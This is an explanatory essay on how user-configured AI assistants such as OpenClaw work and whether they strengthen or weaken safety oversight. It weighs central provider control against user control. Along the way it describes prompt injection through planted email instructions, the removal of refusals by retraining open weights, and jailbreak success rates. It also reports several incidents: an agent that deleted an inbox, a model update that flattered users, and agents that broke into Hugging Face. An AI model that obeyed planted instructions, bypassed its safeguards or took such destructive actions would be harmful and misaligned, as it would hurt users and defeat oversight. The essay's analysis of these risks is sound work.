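# Do User-Configured AI Assistants Help or Hinder Safety Oversight?

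## What user-configured assistants are and what overseeing them involves

A user-configured AI assistant is one whose behaviour its user has changed through written instructions, stored memory, add-ons, permissions or an altered model. These assistants range from a company's chatbot with a few saved preferences to software that people run on their own computers and give access to their mail, files and accounts. People disagree about how large numbers of these assistants affect safety. Some argue that central providers are better able to monitor and correct AI, others argue that user control makes the overall system more resilient and preserves people's autonomy, and others want shared controls that no single company runs.

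OpenClaw, free software that anyone can install, is the most visible assistant that people run themselves. An OpenClaw agent that reads its owner's email is a good first example.

### One request, from message to action

The chipmaker Qualcomm (2026) publishes a tutorial for connecting OpenClaw to Gmail. The owner authorises access in a browser, pastes the resulting address back into the setup program, and then installs a Gmail skill, an add-on containing instructions for doing a task or using a tool. This authorisation covers calendar, contacts, documents, stored files and spreadsheets as well as mail, so the assistant starts with more access than its job needs.

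Suppose the owner now sends a message from a phone, asking the assistant to check whether the plumber has answered and, if so, to accept the Thursday slot. The message goes first to the gateway, a program on the owner's computer that can reject messages from senders the owner has not approved. The gateway is part of the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and permissions and carries out its actions. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the harness then assembles the context, calls the model, runs any tools, sends the reply and saves the record.

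Context means all the text the model reads. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) traced a request through agents of this type and found that the context contained the same parts each time: the assistant's identity files, relevant memories, the chat so far, descriptions of the installed tools and skills, and, at the end, the new message. The harness sends the context to the base model, the trained model the assistant runs on. The base model may run on the owner's machine or on the servers of a provider, a company that sells access to it.

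The model only returns text. Following the instructions in the Gmail skill, it returns a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Here the request is a mail search for the plumber's name. The harness checks that the arguments fit the tool's format, runs the search, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. The context now includes the plumber's letter, and the model returns a second request, to send an acceptance. The loop continues until the model returns a final answer or reaches a limit on steps. The owner's phone shows that Thursday is settled, and the harness writes the session to a database on the owner's disk.

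Every action in this sequence took place in the harness. If the owner uses a provider, it received the text of each call, including the plumber's letter, but ran none of the commands. The letter was also in the same text as the owner's instructions. If someone had planted instructions in the letter, the assistant might have followed those instead, an attack known as prompt injection. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents, including OpenClaw, and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted text in this way.

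### Where OpenClaw came from

The Austrian software engineer Peter Steinberger launched the program in late 2025 as Clawdbot, renamed it Moltbot and settled on OpenClaw in January 2026, according to Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents*. They report that it had over 200,000 stars on GitHub, the main public host for source code, by late February. Pirch and colleagues give more than 360,000 in May, which made it the site's sixth most-starred project. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure attention rather than the number of users. The nearest thing to a usage figure comes from the project itself. When it announced its foundation in mid-2026, OpenClaw claimed 4.5 million "new claws" a week without defining a claw, so the number may well include test copies and agents that were started once and abandoned. Steinberger had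 meanwhile joined OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a move that Fortune (2026) dates to 15 February, and had promised in *OpenClaw, OpenAI and the future* that the project would "stay open and independent". It is now an American non-profit with paid staff. OpenAI is a major donor, and Steinberger still makes the technical decisions, so the project is less independent of the big providers than its talk of owning your AI suggests. Pirch and colleagues count over 100 entries for OpenClaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, 5 of them critical. Version 2.0 reworked memory, skills and security, among much else, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). Dotson (2026) covered that version on 31 August in *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates*. Development has continued since, and OpenClaw released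 *v2026.10.1* in October.

### What a user can change

Instructions are the easiest thing to change, since they are ordinary text files. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* describes separate files for operating instructions, persona and boundaries, facts about the owner, and a few other purposes. The harness copies them into the context when a session begins. Their contents can make the same base model terse or chatty, timid or bold. A rule such as "ask me before you send anything" would normally go in these files, but it works only to the extent that the model follows it, and Pirch and colleagues point out that later text can override it. Similarly, a "Tools" section in the instructions file has no effect on which tools exist.

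Memory also consists of files, but the assistant writes much of it. According to *Agents Unleashed*, both the agent and the user can edit these files. An assistant's behaviour therefore depends partly on its past interactions, so two copies that start with identical settings will come to behave differently. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness periodically compresses older material into a summary, which can omit instructions. Ying and colleagues recount a widely publicised case in which an OpenClaw agent deleted its owner's whole inbox after compression dropped the owner's instruction not to delete any emails.

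A tool is a program with defined inputs that performs an action such as searching the web, sending an email or running a command. A skill is mostly prose describing how to reach some goal with the available tools, though it can also add new ones. Installing a skill widens what the assistant can do but does not determine what it will do, because the model chooses its tool calls afresh each time. Pirch and colleagues stress that the same skill can lead to different calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text. Reading the skill file therefore does not tell an inspector exactly which calls the assistant will make. Pirch and colleagues put the number of available skills at over a million. Users install them from registries, which are public catalogues that vary in how thoroughly they vet their listings.

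Permissions settle which of the model's requests the harness will carry out. A third-party guide to OpenClaw's code, *Security & Permissions*, describes three settings for commands:

- whether the harness blocks all commands, runs only those on an approved list, or allows any
- whether it asks the owner never, always, or only when a command is off the list
- whether the command runs in a sealed-off environment, on the gateway's own machine or on another connected device

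The same person may make very different choices in different settings. In trend's interview *Chancen der KI*, Steinberger said he gives his private agents a lot of freedom, while each agent at work has to justify itself to a "Guardian" agent before taking actions such as sending files. Permissions restrict agents more tightly than instructions because software enforces them, but they are weaker than an operating system's permissions. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, the check on file access ran with the same privileges as the code that handles incoming text, so an attacker who subverts that code may also get past the check. Defaults also matter because many people never change them. By default, an OpenClaw agent with the messaging tool can send messages across conversations and from one chat service to another.

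The last component is the model's weights, the numbers produced by training. An OpenClaw user can swap one model for another by editing a line of configuration. The same instructions, memories, skills and permissions then run on a model that behaves differently and refuses different requests. Altering the model itself generally requires open weights, which are weights the developer has published for download. A user who has them can train the model further, even to remove its refusals. A provider's customer normally cannot do this, except through whatever limited retraining the provider sells.

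### Four arrangements

How much of this a user can access depends on who runs the harness and who runs the model. A *basic hosted assistant* runs entirely on a provider's servers and offers few settings. A *configurable hosted assistant* also runs there but accepts the user's own instructions, memory and add-ons. Anthropic's help page *Gmail* describes one such add-on for the company's assistant, Claude. The add-on can only read and search mail, so it could find the plumber's letter, but the owner would have to write the acceptance. On plans for organisations, an account owner must enable the add-on before anyone else can connect.

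An assistant's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it. With a *self-run assistant on a provider's model*, the operator controls the harness and pays a provider for each model call. The mail agent above is an example if its owner uses a model such as Claude. A *self-run assistant on open weights* needs no provider. The chipmaker NVIDIA packages one as NemoClaw. According to OpenClaw, a single command installs the harness, NVIDIA's open Nemotron models and a protected environment for running them.

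| Arrangement | Who can see the activity | Who can change the software | Who can cut off access | Who can identify the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic hosted assistant | Provider, in full; user, through the interface | Provider | Provider | Provider, which operates it and also holds the user's account details |
| Configurable hosted assistant | Provider; makers of add-ons see requests to their own services | Provider; user, within the settings on offer; add-on makers, their own part | Provider; an organisation's account owner, for add-ons; connected services | Provider, as above; connected services know the linked account |
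| Self-run, provider's model | Operator, in full; provider sees the text of model calls | Operator, the harness; provider, the model | Operator; provider, for its own model only; connected services | Provider, from the paying account; connected services, from the linked account |
| Self-run, open weights | Operator; connected services see only what reaches them | Operator, including the model | Operator; connected services, each for itself | Connected services, if the linked account is genuine; otherwise perhaps nobody |

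The connected services in the table are firms such as Google, whose mail system the assistant uses. They are involved whichever model the assistant runs on, and in the last row they are often the only outside party with any control over the assistant.

The third row is less simple in practice than it looks. If a provider closes an operator's account, the harness keeps its memory, skills and permissions, and the operator can quickly connect it to another model. Some operators also buy their model calls through a reseller. One example in OpenClaw's documentation reaches the Kimi model through a reseller named OpenRouter. The model's provider may then know only the reseller. Agent identifiers could close part of that gap. These are labels on an assistant's actions that show an AI is acting and may show for whom.

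The computer's location also doesn't determine who can see what. OpenClaw can send coding work to a rented cloud machine, but the lasting transcript stays on the operator's gateway, and the rented machine gets only the context it needs for each turn. The underlying code doesn't determine who can see what either. Microsoft built Scout, a line of always-on agents for businesses, on OpenClaw's technology and added its own security controls, and an employee who uses a Scout agent may have little more say over it than over any other office software.

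### Audit, monitoring and incident response

An audit is a planned examination of a system against stated criteria, before or during use. For example, a laboratory may audit a base model before release by testing its willingness to help with a cyberattack. This happens before any user has added a memory or a skill. OpenClaw's `openclaw security audit` command instead examines an individual installation, checking it against a list of known weak settings and grading each finding by severity. The operator decides whether to run the command and whether to act on the result.

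Monitoring means observing a system on an ongoing basis while it is in use, to notice harmful or unexpected behaviour. A provider can monitor all its accounts at once by searching the text of model calls for suspicious patterns. An operator sees only one installation but can see all of it, and can add a plugin that inspects every tool call and blocks bad ones before the harness runs them. OpenClaw's loop has built-in support for such plugins.

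Self-run software is designed to treat its operator as trusted, which makes oversight difficult for outsiders. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports one trust boundary per gateway, around a single operator or a team whose members trust each other, and OpenClaw advises treating anyone who can modify the gateway's configuration as a trusted operator. That is reasonable for a personal tool, but if an assistant does damage, its operator holds the logs an investigator would want and can edit or delete them.

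Incident response begins when prevention has failed, and it has five stages: find, trace, stop, repair and report. Suppose an impostor wrote the letter in the mail agent's inbox and hid an instruction in it that led the assistant to send them a bank statement. Somebody first has to notice the incident, and the owner may not, because the final message on the phone still states that Thursday is settled. Tracing means working back from the outgoing mail to the letter that caused it, and establishing which skill, model and permission let it through. To stop the harm, the owner can revoke the authorisation at Google, switch off the skill or shut down the gateway. A provider that had noticed the incident could refuse further calls from the account.

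Repair is slower. The bank statement can't be recovered, but the owner can fix the vulnerability and should also search the assistant's memory, since Pirch and colleagues warn that injected text can persist there and influence later behaviour. If the fault lay in the harness or in a popular skill, every other installation with the same version needs the fix, and on self-run machines each operator has to install it. Reporting means telling those who can act on the information, including the bank, the maintainers of the skill, the provider and perhaps a regulator. With a basic hosted assistant, one company can carry out most of these steps itself. With a self-run assistant on open weights, the bank may be the first to notice, only the owner can trace the event, and the maintainers of the harness or skill, who may never have heard of the bank or the owner, have to supply the fix.

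## The case that central providers oversee AI better

The argument for central oversight generalises from the contrast between a basic hosted assistant, where one company can handle most of an incident, and a self-run assistant on open weights, where nobody can:

1. Good oversight needs someone who sees what an assistant does, knows which version is running, can change it for everyone at once, and can be held to account for the result.
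2. A provider that hosts an assistant meets all four conditions.
3. Each step towards user control removes at least one of them, and nobody else makes up the loss.
4. Oversight therefore weakens as user configuration spreads.

The argument depends mostly on its premise about user control, which fits some arrangements much better than others. A provider whose customers save their own instructions and memories can still read all of them and can replace the model overnight. It loses only some knowledge of what is running, since it can no longer predict how a particular assistant will behave from the model's version number. The provider loses far more when the harness moves to the operator's computer, because it no longer sees the actions and cannot repair the software that carries them out. It can still change the model or refuse to serve it, but it loses that power too once the weights are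 public. Most of the evidence concerns models with public weights, so it has little bearing on a hosted chatbot with a few saved preferences.

### What central control achieves

OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, is a good example of a provider fixing a model centrally. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) recount in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that after OpenAI updated the model in April 2025, outside evaluators found it excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version. They contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could publish a better version of that model but could not make anyone switch to it.

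The episode is strong evidence that a provider can change a model for everyone, but weaker evidence that a provider notices what needs changing. On this account, people outside the company discovered the problem, even though the company had all the traffic.

Hosting also lets a provider combine safeguards such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring for misuse and closing accounts. The second key update to the International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes this layering as a common strategy. It also reports that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts, which shows why developers want more than one layer. Once the weights are public, the developer can count only on the safeguards it trained into the model, and others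 can remove even those.

Accountability is harder to assess. Casper and colleagues point out that an open-weight model often passes through many hands, sometimes in several countries, and that anyone along the way can add a harmful behaviour. Researchers have methods for working out which model descends from which, even from the weights alone, but these help only with copies that someone can obtain and inspect. With a hosted model, there is at least a company to contact, though it may not be made to answer. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the White House framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models is voluntary, and so far it reportedly excludes open ones.

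Having these powers also doesn't guarantee that a provider will control its own systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself. Supporters of central hosting can rightly reply that OpenAI was at least in a position to shut its agents down, but this is a weaker claim than saying that providers oversee AI well.

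### Who holds it, and how far they go

The laboratories' own case for restricting access is narrower than the full argument for central oversight. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains why Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself. The company expected other models to catch up and wanted defenders to have a head start. Those partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Giving defenders a head start is a reason to hold back a dangerous capability for a while, but it has little bearing on whether people should run their own mail assistants.

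Fasano and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that Hugging Face had used, and got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells hosted models and competes with Z.ai, so its results need an independent check. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already tested the previous version, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports more mixed results. The model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused in ten tests that asked it to develop working exploits. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI planted in emails, calendar entries and documents succeeded against it, although the American hosted models resisted longer against attacks that CAISI's software kept refining.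 An open-weight model can evidently resist ordinary prompt injection fairly well, which matters to the owner of a mail assistant.

OpenAI publishes the weights of some of its models, so it presumably doesn't believe that every model should stay hosted. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", which leaves room for releasing models that lack them.

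Other writers say only that nobody can undo a release. Casper and colleagues credit open weights with wider research and less concentrated power, and their paper lists problems to solve so that developers can release models more safely. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns of permanent misuse risk but uses open weights in its own safety research. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), holds that no one can contain a released model but rejects the choice between open and closed. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report comes close to this position. According to a summary by IISD, a policy institute, misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, and society needs to become better at absorbing the harm. Someone could hold any of these positions without supporting central hosting as a general rule. Many people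 also object that a company able to see and change everything has too much power over its users.

### Why nobody can undo a release

Model weights are files, so anyone who has downloaded them can keep and share copies. The developer can delete its download page, and hosting companies can stop serving the model. Those steps make the model harder to get, but they don't remove the copies people already have.

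The safeguards are not much more durable. Filters outside the model are ordinary software, and an operator who runs the whole system can leave them out. Refusals are part of the model, but further training can remove them. Casper and colleagues report that in outside tests, even the best tamper-resistant training withstands only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. People have already published thousands of text models altered specifically to disable safeguards.

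Casper and colleagues cite research in which harmless retraining also weakened a model's safeguards, so an owner who only wants an assistant to sound more like the family business could lose some of its refusals without noticing.

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, is more promising. Some developers have considerably reduced a model's knowledge of biological weapons this way, though a similar attempt with gpt-oss had little effect. It is also unclear how to do this for hacking, where attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge. And in one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, a model trained this way answered questions well when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the missing information. An assistant's harness can supply the same kind of text through web search.

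Mistakes are therefore more serious when a release can't be reversed. A provider can fix a flaw in a hosted model by replacing the model, but a flawed copy of a released model stays in use for as long as anyone prefers it. Most users will switch when something better appears, but someone who values the flaw has no reason to. The same permanence attracts other people to open weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists a dependable base that no provider can alter or withdraw as one of the benefits of open weights.

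### How far open models trail

A common reply is that the strongest models are hosted, so the models that go unmonitored are weaker and matter less. The strength of this reply depends partly on how long open models remain weaker than hosted ones.

Evaluators usually measure the gap between open and closed models by finding how much earlier a closed model first reached an open model's score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this with an index that combines many tests. AISI uses short hacking tasks and a simulated attack on a company network, and CAISI runs its own tests. Two later estimates cover newer models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, for Epoch) measures the gap in hacking, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index from the firm Artificial Analysis.

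| Source | Date | Ability measured | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Leading models since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on the simulated attack |
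| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |

The lag is therefore between two and seven months, depending on the model and the test. These figures don't show a clear trend. AISI found a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models had been catching up on its tests, but Barry's later estimate for a newer model is near the top of AISI's 2026 range. AISI and Barry used different tests, and closed models had made a large jump in hacking ability in April. An open model's lag also grows between releases, as Kimi's did, because closed models keep improving while the published file stays the same.

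Release dates can understate how far open models trail closed ones. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case the real gap is wider. The gap is also wider for individuals, because their hardware limits which models they can run. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers an analysis by Mozilla, an advocate of open models, which put the overall gap at 4.4 months. But the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best for a single graphics chip scored 23 below. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and most people who use a model of that size will do so through some company's servers. That company could monitor them and cut them off, even if the model's developer cannot.

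### Whether the lag makes unmonitored models harmless

The reply had some force in mid-2026 for the most demanding attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3, which appeared that July, well below the leading closed models. In tests on 41 vulnerabilities, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The leading models did so for 20 on average. But Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack on a company network, which had no active defenders, in one of ten attempts.

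A model does not become less capable of harm when a better one appears. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) demonstrated in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that by October GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The model was still months behind the best closed models on Barry's measure, but that lag would not have protected Firefox users.

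The reply also doesn't account for ordinary accidents. An assistant doesn't need frontier abilities to delete an inbox or send a bank statement to an impostor, and a weaker model may well be easier to fool. Open models are also widely used. Eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, according to Mozilla figures reported by Tom's Hardware. OpenRouter is only one marketplace for developers, so the figures don't cover all assistants, but a good deal of everyday activity clearly runs on models that their developers cannot withdraw.

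### What overseers can do with a few months

AISI calls the lag "preparation time". While a new capability exists only in hosted models, evaluators can learn what it looks like and build tests for the open models that will follow. Software maintainers can look for the flaws those models will find, as Anthropic's partners did. Four to seven months is enough time for much of that work, but probably not enough to write and pass a law.

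Developers can gain a little more time by releasing a model in stages, as Casper and colleagues recommend. Kimi K3 became available on 16 July, with its weights due by the 27th. On the 23rd, the British and American institutes reported in their first findings that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to develop exploits. Its developer, Moonshot AI, could still have withheld the weights at that point.

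Defenders may benefit less from the lag than its length suggests. Ament and colleagues had GLM-5.3 work backwards from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, and it produced attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Just loading a web page could then expose a visitor's files and saved browser passwords. Early access helps defenders find flaws, but it also leads to more published fixes, and each fix can guide an attacker until users get the update.

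## The case that user control makes AI safer and keeps people autonomous

The powers that let a provider oversee an assistant also give it power over the person who uses it. Most supporters of user control start from that worry, but they usually add others, and four separate arguments tend to run together:

- **Loyalty:** an assistant that the user controls serves the user and not a company.
- **Robustness:** many different systems are unlikely to fail at the same moment, while a single shared one can fail everybody.
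- **Scrutiny:** when more people can open up a system, more of them can test and repair it.
- **Freedom from a single overseer:** no company or government should be able to watch, restrict or cut off everyone's assistant.

The arguments about robustness and scrutiny concern safety outcomes, so evidence could prove them wrong. The objection to a single overseer is mainly about rights. Someone can believe that a company has no right to read her mail even if reading it would prevent some accidents. The loyalty argument is partly about outcomes and partly about rights, since a disloyal assistant can cost its user money, and deceiving the user would be wrong even if the user lost nothing.

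### Whose side the assistant is on

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) compares AI assistants with human intermediaries. A lawyer represents one side, while a matchmaker goes back and forth between two and may have his own interests. The big online platforms are matchmakers that also write the rules and take a cut. Such a company would control a "platform agent" and run it for the company's benefit. An "agent advocate" would act only for its user, either on the user's hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

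They expect platform agents to make familiar problems worse. Targeted advertising now shifts behaviour slightly across huge numbers of people, nearly all of whom ignore any given advert. An assistant that has read years of one person's mail could tailor its persuasion to that person. Someone who leaves the shopping to an assistant also does less research herself, so she is less likely to notice a bad recommendation. If she asked it to find a plumber, it could pick the firm that paid its provider the most commission, and she would see only that the visit was booked. Switching to a rival would also be hard, because the new assistant would have to learn everything about her again.

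Privacy International raises the same suspicion in *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?*, because Google and Meta earn their money from advertising and Amazon from placing goods in its marketplace. It also points out that a company can change what data it collects with one software update, so today's assurances may not last.

This is a forecast based on how search, shopping and social media companies have behaved. Neither source measures how often assistants steer users. The forecast applies less to companies that earn their money from subscriptions, because they have less reason to push particular plumbers. But Kapoor and colleagues expect the newer AI firms to want to become platforms too.

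Running an assistant on the user's own computer does not make it loyal, because it can still serve a stranger by obeying a letter the stranger planted. Kapoor and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to make an agent reliably loyal to its user, and that a firm selling advocates could later change sides for the same commercial reasons. They also assume that few people will build their own agents. Most would choose an advocate from a small company, preferably one using open weights, because a company that depends on a provider's closed model is exposed to changes in that provider's strategy.

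In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier proposes giving users control of their data and leaving the models to others. Each person would have a data store, separate from any AI system, holding their messages, purchases and the inferences other systems have made about them. Any model could read from it with permission. The owner could grant access to one part, revoke it, correct mistakes and see who had read what. The store would have to protect the data from tampering as well as theft, and it would need some way to prove to others, such as a bank considering a loan, that the data is accurate.

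A configurable hosted assistant could use such a store, so this part of the loyalty argument does not require anyone to run a harness. But the store controls only what a model can read. Once a provider's model has the plumber's letter, the owner depends on the provider to handle it properly. Schneier, who works on a data-ownership system of this kind at the company Inrupt, thinks no existing AI system comes close to deserving the access a good assistant would need.

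### A model trained to emulate its owner

The essayist Gwern Branwen takes loyalty furthest in *Guardian Angels* (2026), proposing to give each person a model trained to emulate their values, preferences and personality. The idea came partly from his great-aunt, who had let her voicemail fill up on purpose because she no longer trusted herself to spot scams, and whose daughter screened her calls. Gwern expects that within a few years he too will face machine-made fraud he can't recognise, and he wants software that can screen it for him.

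He considers an ordinary chatbot a poor candidate because its training doesn't settle whom it works for. Developers train it to follow anyone's instructions, and its only information about the current user is the text in its context. Some user somewhere could reasonably ask it to email a list of passwords to Russia, so the model may well do it.

A guardian angel would instead learn about its owner through training, which changes the weights:

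1. The developer starts with a model that can imitate many kinds of people, before training has narrowed it to one helpful assistant.
2. Further training on the owner's emails, chats, notes and past sessions teaches it to predict what the owner would write or choose.
3. Several slightly different copies run together. If they disagree about what the owner would want, the system asks.
4. The system trains on the answer at once, so the correction outlasts the session. It mixes in some older general text to keep the model from losing its other skills.

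The protection is supposed to come from predicting the owner accurately. Suppose the plumber's letter contains a hidden order to send a bank statement. The owner would not obey it, so a model that predicts the owner well should not either. It would treat the order as an oddity in the letter. The same model could screen incoming messages and flag any request that seemed out of character. Gwern also wants "mental sovereignty", meaning that nobody else's rules or commercial aims should shape how the system influences its owner.

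There is little evidence for any of this yet. Gwern presents the resistance to prompt injection as speculation. He has founded a startup around the idea, but in the summer of 2026 he was still exploring a first prototype, a fairly small model to be trained on about a gigabyte of his own writing. People also fall for fraud, so a faithful copy of someone who trusts a convincing fake letter from the bank would trust it too. Gwern wants the model to match its owner's output "but with higher quality". The model would then have to depart from the owner in exactly the right places, which brings back much of the general alignment problem that he says guardian angels can't solve.

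He calls local models a dangerous temptation, because most people do not want to maintain servers and a thief or a relative can get at a computer in the house. He would instead put each guardian on a tamper-proof machine in a data centre, with encrypted connections and a way for the owner to check which software is running. If the encryption worked, the company hosting the machine could not read the owner's data or secretly replace the model. It would therefore lose most of the powers that the case for central oversight depends on, even though the guardian ran in its building. Training a model during use costs at least three times as much as running a fixed one, and he tells designers to aim for a system costing over $1,000 a month.

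### Many systems and many defences

When OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, everyone using that model was exposed to the same fault. If people used a wider mix of models and settings, a bad update would reach fewer of them. This holds only if the systems really differ, and thousands of OpenClaw agents that share the same harness, model and popular skills may not.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan oppose "nonproliferation", the attempt to keep dangerous capabilities from most people. It was partly enforceable for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, its main techniques are public, and restrictions delay its spread by a few months at most. If a discovery then made training much cheaper, a country that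 had relied on restriction would have few other defences in place. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather focus on resilience, which means making likely targets harder to damage and quicker to recover.

Kapoor and Narayanan cite automated software for finding security flaws as a precedent. These tools have outperformed unaided people for years and anyone can download them, yet defenders have benefited greatly, partly because they have fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that 15-year-olds could take down large shopping sites in the early days of the internet, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today. The Firefox exploits suggest how the precedent could fail, since a hospital that takes months to install updates gains little from having the same model as its attackers.

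The resilience argument also covers only part of the case for user control, because it is a reason to leave open weights available but not to let an assistant run any command its owner likes. Many of the measures Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, such as security testing for hospitals and better screening of synthetic biology orders, depend on public money and coordination between agencies.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, has long argued for technologies that help defenders without concentrating power, and he now runs a private assistant on his own equipment. His account of it, *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, opens by warning readers not to copy the tools and assume they are secure. *AI's Safety Net Is Fraying*, a sympathetic report on his wider proposals in the cryptocurrency publication Bankless, describes software for verifying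 what an agent does on the user's device, and wallets that limit what it can spend. An agent with a $50 wallet can lose no more than $50 however badly the model behaves, far less than it might lose with access to a bank account. A prepaid card would do much the same without a blockchain, and Bankless concedes that using Ethereum's tools for AI safety is still a hobbyist pursuit.

In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, calls Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 against the July attack a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. The episode shows that an open model helped one technically strong company, but it can't show whether attackers or poorly staffed organisations gain more when both have the same model.

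### Who gets to look inside

Giada Pistilli, an ethicist at Hugging Face, argues in *Preserving Agency* that safety needs communities as well as companies. If developers publish their safeguards, other people can learn how they work, adapt them to groups the developer knows little about and keep improving them. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this view because it hosts open models, but some large laboratories have moved the same way. In late 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that applies safety policies written by whoever deploys it. An operator could use it to check an assistant's outgoing mail against her own rules. Pistilli and Kaffee welcomed the release in *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025) but thought a healthy system would need much more.

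Publishing filters and harness code may well let outside testers find flaws before attackers do. A common objection is that attackers can study published safeguards too, but secrecy is a weak defence for filters and harness code. Open weights are different because people can remove the safeguards as well as study them.

Because OpenClaw's code is public, researchers could look for flaws without asking anyone. Its long list of recorded vulnerabilities suggests that they did, although it may also mean that the code was bad. Outsiders can examine hosted systems to some extent. They found GPT-4o's flattery by using the model, but they could not fix it. An OpenClaw owner who finds a flaw can fix her own harness the same evening, but other people benefit only if she shares the fix and they install it.

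Anyone can read OpenClaw's code, but hardly anyone except the owner can find out what a particular OpenClaw agent did last night. Moving from hosted to self-run assistants therefore makes the software easier to inspect but hides more of what it does in daily use, and open code can't make up for that loss.

Pistilli sees a role for regulators alongside volunteers. She cites a "Dual Governance" framework from her colleague Avijit Ghosh and co-authors, in which regulators would evaluate and certify community-built safety tools and publicly list the successful ones. She accepts that some cases will still need safety measures imposed from above.

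### The power of a single overseer

A provider that can cut off individual users can also be forced to cut off all of them. In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer in order to comply. A mail assistant running on Fable 5 would have lost its model through no fault of its owner, while one running on downloaded weights would have kept working. Supporters of central oversight can cite the same event as proof that the authorities can stop a model quickly, and the dispute is over who, if anyone, should have that power.

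Surveillance is a more everyday worry. Privacy International notes that Amazon has employed people to listen to conversations with its Alexa assistant, and that the newer Alexa+ sends every request to Amazon's servers. Gwern adds that under the American third-party doctrine, information people hand to a company has much weaker constitutional protection than papers kept at home.

Kapoor and colleagues point out that providers can also use the techniques that stop a model from assisting with crimes to enforce any other rule they choose, legitimate or not. Skilled attackers may get around these techniques, but most customers won't. Kapoor and colleagues argue that people who can deal with each other only through a self-interested intermediary are subject to its arbitrary power. This would be true even of a company that had behaved well so far. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source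 AI Behind the Frontier*, calls the likely result "digital feudalism", in which users can't properly inspect, adapt or control the services they depend on.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that government restrictions on a general-purpose tool limit the liberty of many people who have done no harm in order to hinder a few who might. They recall that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

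People can fear concentrated power without supporting the release of every model. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez reject the idea that we must choose between a few dominant laboratories and powerful open models without adequate safety oversight.

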